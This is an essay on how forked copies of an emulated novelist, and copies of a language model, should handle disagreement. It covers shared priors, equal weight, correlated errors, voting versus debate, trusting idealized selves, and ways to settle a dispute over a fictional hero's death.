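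The proof starts with the set of all situations compatible with what is common knowledge. Iris's possible evidence divides this set into groups. Her probability for the claim must be the same number, q, in every group, or it would not be common knowledge. The claim's probability over the whole set is an average across the groups, so it is also q. The same reasoning for Nora gives q′. Because they share a prior, they must assign the claim the same probability over the whole set, so q = q′.

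For example, suppose both forks start at 50%. Iris then reads letters that are four times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong, which takes her to 80%. Nora reads other letters that are twice as likely if Iris is wrong as if she is right, which takes her to 33%. If they tell each other only these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two sets of letters are also independent apart from their connection to the truth, the combined odds are 4 × ½ = 2 to 1, so both should move to 67%. Averaging their numbers would give about 57%.

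Forks that agree may not have used all the evidence they have between them. Suppose the death makes sense only if exactly one of two clues is already in print, and each clue has an independent 50% chance of being there. Iris has checked one clue and Nora the other. Both still put the chance that the death makes sense at 50%, but they would know the answer if they told each other what they had found. Forks should therefore exchange reasons as well as probabilities.

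Ordinary people can deny that they share a prior, but Iris and Nora had the same state of mind a month ago. If they had been perfect reasoners, only new evidence could have made them disagree. Real copies can also diverge because they happen to think of different things, as happened in the branching experiments with language models. If Iris and Nora saw the same evidence and still disagree, at least part of their disagreement is noise in how the novelist thinks. This is useful to the publisher because a single copy would have given one opinion without revealing that it could easily have given the other.

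### Giving a copy's view equal weight

The philosopher Adam Elga defends the equal weight view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before the dispute, Iris would have said that she and Nora were equally likely to be right if they disagreed on such a question. Elga argues that she should keep to that judgement once they do disagree, and not count her own reasoning on the disputed point as a reason to favour herself. Otherwise she could look back on a hundred disputes, decide that she had been right in most of them, and conclude, without checking any answers, that she was the better judge.

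Neither Iris nor Nora has a good reason to favour herself unless she can point to a mistake the other will recognise, or to evidence the other lacks. One objection is that Iris may in fact have reasoned well and Nora badly, in which case Iris seems to discard a good argument, but Nora can raise the same objection.

Elga allows that people in political and moral disputes often don't have to give their opponents' views equal weight, because they also disagree about many related questions and so never regarded each other as equally reliable. Iris and Nora can't easily use this exception, because they have the same education and the same opinion of nearly every book they have read.

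They might instead decide that both are reasonable. Roger White (2005) argues against this in *Epistemic Permissiveness*. If the same evidence permitted two opposite conclusions, he asks, why not take a pill that produces one of them at random? Iris would seem as likely to reach the truth that way as by weighing the evidence. When two forks of a language model disagree, the random numbers used to choose their words may have determined which conclusion each one reached, much as White's pill would.

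Miriam Schoenfield (2014) replies in *Permission to Believe* that people can have different standards of reasoning. For example, one person may give more weight to simple explanations and another to explanations that fit every detail. Each thinks her own standards are more likely to lead to the truth, so her conclusion does not seem arbitrary to her, and she has reason to refuse a pill that might give her a belief her standards don't support.

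Schoenfield's reply helps Iris and Nora very little after a month, because they still have nearly the same standards. It would help more if the publisher checked on them only once a week, because 19 subjective years would pass between checks, and by then they might have learned to trust different kinds of evidence. The publisher might then think one of them had made a mistake, when they actually disagreed because each had settled into a different outlook.

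### Facts and taste

Iris and Nora can separate the factual part of their dispute by writing down what each expects to happen. They might predict how many readers would finish each version, or whether a reviewer would find the death too sudden. They can check some claims at once, such as a claim by Nora that the second book promised the hero a long life.

Even if they come to agree on all these points, Iris may still want the hero to die because she likes stories in which people suffer for their courage, while Nora may want the hero to grow old and become a little ridiculous. Philosophers disagree about whether such a preference can be mistaken. The publisher doesn't have to resolve that, because each fork can write her own version of the book. That wouldn't resolve a factual disagreement, such as whether most readers would give up, because the forks can't both be right.

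### Why a hundred copies are worth about two judges

A publisher might try to settle the factual question by making a hundred forks of the novelist. Suppose each fork estimates the share of readers who would finish the series. Each estimate has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two forks have correlation r. We can think of each error as the sum of a part that all the forks share, with variance rs², and a part of the fork's own, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging n estimates leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the other part by n. The variance of the average is therefore

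s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

With n = 100 and r = 0.5, the variance of the forks' average is 0.505s². The average of two independent judges has a variance of 0.5s², so the hundred forks are slightly less accurate than two independent judges. No number of forks can be more accurate than 1/r independent judges, which is two in this case. The table gives the number of independent judges that would be as accurate as the forks.

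| Correlation r | 2 forks | 10 forks | 100 forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the novelist has always overestimated how much readers enjoy sad endings, all her forks will start with the same error. Their agreement shows that the estimate doesn't depend on one fork's passing thoughts, but it gives little evidence that the estimate is right.

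The value of r for real forks is hard to estimate. A researcher would need many questions with known answers and would have to see how often the forks were wrong in the same direction. Smolin and Wilder traced half of the variation in answers to the line of reasoning, but that share is not r, because it describes how answers spread around the model's own average, not how far that average is from the truth.

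Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, lists correlation as one way Claude differs from a human professional. Because all copies of a model generation have the same weights, their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes add up. A human editor with a prejudice against sad endings affects a few books a year, but a model with the same prejudice could affect every manuscript its copies read.

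Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

The forks' similarity is an advantage if the publisher wants to know what this novelist would usually choose, rather than what readers will do. Averaging their choices removes each fork's passing thoughts and leaves the novelist's general taste. If 90 of 100 forks let the hero live, Iris's plan is probably unusual for the novelist, though it may still make the better book.

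### Voting and debate

A majority vote makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose each fork has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their random choices are independent. One fork is right 60% of the time, but a majority of 101 forks is right about 98% of the time. If each fork has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Voting improves accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong, and the size of the majority doesn't show which kind of question it is.

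The forks could also debate, which would let them correct each other. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with voting on seven sets of language tasks and found that the vote alone produced most of the improvement that other researchers had credited to debate. They also proved that in a simple mathematical model of debate, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from one round to the next. In that model, wrong agents persuade right ones as much as the reverse. Debate helped more when the researchers changed the procedure to favour corrections.

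This fits the difference between Iris's letters and her passing thoughts. A discussion adds evidence if Iris has letters that Nora hasn't read, but if both have read the same letters, one may only persuade the other to share her opinion. A debate about the hero is most likely to help when someone can check the claims, for example by finding the page of the second book that contains the promise.

The form of the question matters too. For the strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability captured more than 90% of what all the other answers together revealed about the model's remaining choices. Asking each fork for a probability would therefore tell the publisher more than asking for a yes or no. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the researchers described the action as a bet, even when the stakes were equivalent. If the publisher asks Iris to bet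 on the death and asks Nora only for her opinion, part of their disagreement may come from the wording.

### Trusting a faster self

The publisher could also ask a third fork that has run for a thousand subjective years. Suppose it reports that the hero must die. Many people believe, roughly, that what is good for a person is what an ideal version of that person would want, with more knowledge and more time to reflect. Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines this view in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* and finds it most convincing for simple factual mistakes. In one of his examples, a man wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that the puppy is a robot without feelings. A better-informed version of the man would see that his efforts are wasted.

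But ideal versions of one person may disagree about other things. A person might become an egoist if they read a certain novel early but not if they read it late, even if they eventually read the same books either way. Carlsmith doubts that any neutral rule determines which order is right. Asking the ideal self to choose the rule doesn't help, because each version may approve of the process that produced it. The fork that came to love tragedy, for example, will think it learned something in its thousand years, even if another fork thinks it lost its sense of humour.

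Adding more checks leads to the same difficulty. The publisher could have ten copies approve every step of the fast fork's thinking and another ten approve those approvals, but could always add another level. Carlsmith considers the hope that all reasonable procedures would reach the same answer. He notes that even if they didn't, they might all rule out some options. For example, nearly every version of the novelist might refuse to have the hero die by slipping on a bar of soap, even if they never agreed on whether he should die at all.

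Carlsmith suggests treating such imagined selves as advisers. The person asking for advice still has to choose, and by choosing she partly decides what kind of person to become. He is most willing to defer to versions of himself that he can still understand, and he trusts them less as they become stranger.

The novelist therefore has more reason to trust her faster copy on some questions than on others. If it reports that the hero's death contradicts a date in the first book, anyone can check. If it predicts what readers will feel, its record of earlier predictions matters more than how many years it has been thinking. If it says only that its taste has improved, she has no independent way to tell whether its taste is better or just different. She could let the copy reflect for a year at a time and ask it to explain any new opinion before it continued. That would at least show her where she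 stopped agreeing, though a long series of small changes could still lead her to accept a view she would have rejected at the start.

### Ways to settle the dispute

A vote between Iris and Nora would end in a tie. The publisher could make more forks, but the result would depend on the point from which they were copied. A hundred copies of Iris as she is now will mostly vote with Iris. Copies of the novelist from the end of the third book are fairer, because they have not yet taken a side. Hanson expects that one vote per emulation would work badly in politics, and prefers votes weighted by speed, which would require intrusive monitoring. Without such a safeguard, someone who can easily make copies can create a majority in any vote among them.

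Another method is to defer to the original. If Iris kept running on the old computer while Nora started on a new one, Iris may claim to be the original, but she has no special authority under Parfit's argument, since both had the same state at the fork. The publisher could instead restore the copy saved at the end of the third book. She remembers best what those books were meant to promise, which could be valuable if the forks had been apart for 19 years. After only a month apart, they have forgotten little that she knows. She also lacks the month they spent thinking about the ending, and if the publisher gives her a month to do the same, she becomes a third fork.

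The novelist might have tried to prevent the dispute by deciding, before the fork, that one copy would kill the hero and the other would save him. Parfit discusses such plans. A man about to divide can intend to continue his career as one of the resulting people and try something new as the other. But if he is torn between duty and desire, he can't escape the conflict by assigning one to each, because the person assigned to duty will be just as torn as he was. Likewise, the copy assigned to kill the hero may find that she can't write the scene.

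Merging two drafts is easy when their differences are compatible. Iris may have written a better storm and Nora a better wedding, and the book can contain both. The hero's fate is harder to merge, because a compromise in which he disappears at sea might lack both the force of Iris's ending and the comfort of Nora's. Parfit describes a similar problem with merging two people. If one loves Palladio's buildings and the other Giotto's paintings, the merged person can love both. But if one always votes Labour and the other always votes Conservative, with equal conviction, the merged person is a floating voter. Similarly, an author made by merging Iris and Nora might not care whether the hero lived. Hanson assumes that nobody will know how to reorganise an emulated mind beyond a limited set of small changes, so the forks would probably have to merge their drafts rather than themselves.

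Publishing both versions avoids the compromise. If the forks work in parallel, each can write the remaining seven books in 2.6 days, without delaying the series. The extra version takes seven more subjective years of computing. Readers could choose an ending, and their choices would help answer the factual question, though not fully, because people who know that the hero lives in another version may mind his death less. The two forks would also compete for the same readers. Hanson expects groups of copies from one original to discourage their members from arguing or competing, to keep the group united.

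None of these methods helps much if Iris's reason is a secret. Perhaps the hero is based on a real man, and his family has told Iris something in confidence that would make a happy ending cruel. She can't repeat it to Nora. Hanson describes a "safe" for such cases. Two short-lived copies meet inside it, and only one bit of information, such as a yes or a no, comes out.

Iris and Nora would each send in a copy. Iris's copy shows Nora's copy the family's letter, and the two discuss it for a subjective hour, or 3.6 seconds at k = 1000. Nora's copy then sends out "yes" if she now agrees that the hero should die and "no" if she doesn't. Both copies end inside the safe, so the secret doesn't get out. Nora has good reason to trust the answer, because it comes from a copy who shares her taste and began the discussion with her opinion. Hanson suggests that political leaders could use safes similarly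 to reassure citizens about matters they can't make public.

The method has weaknesses. Iris's copy might show a forged letter, so Nora's copy needs to be able to check it from inside the safe. Nora's copy might also give in to an hour of skilful pleading, and the single bit wouldn't show it. If the forks used the safe twenty times with different questions, the answers could reveal up to twenty bits, which might be enough to guess the secret. An operator could do something similar with language models by opening a new session with Nora's text and the letter, allowing only a one-word answer, and deleting the session afterwards.

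Even an honest "yes" would make the book hard for Nora to write. She would know that reading the letter would lead her to agree to the hero's death, but she would have to write his last chapter without knowing why she would agree.
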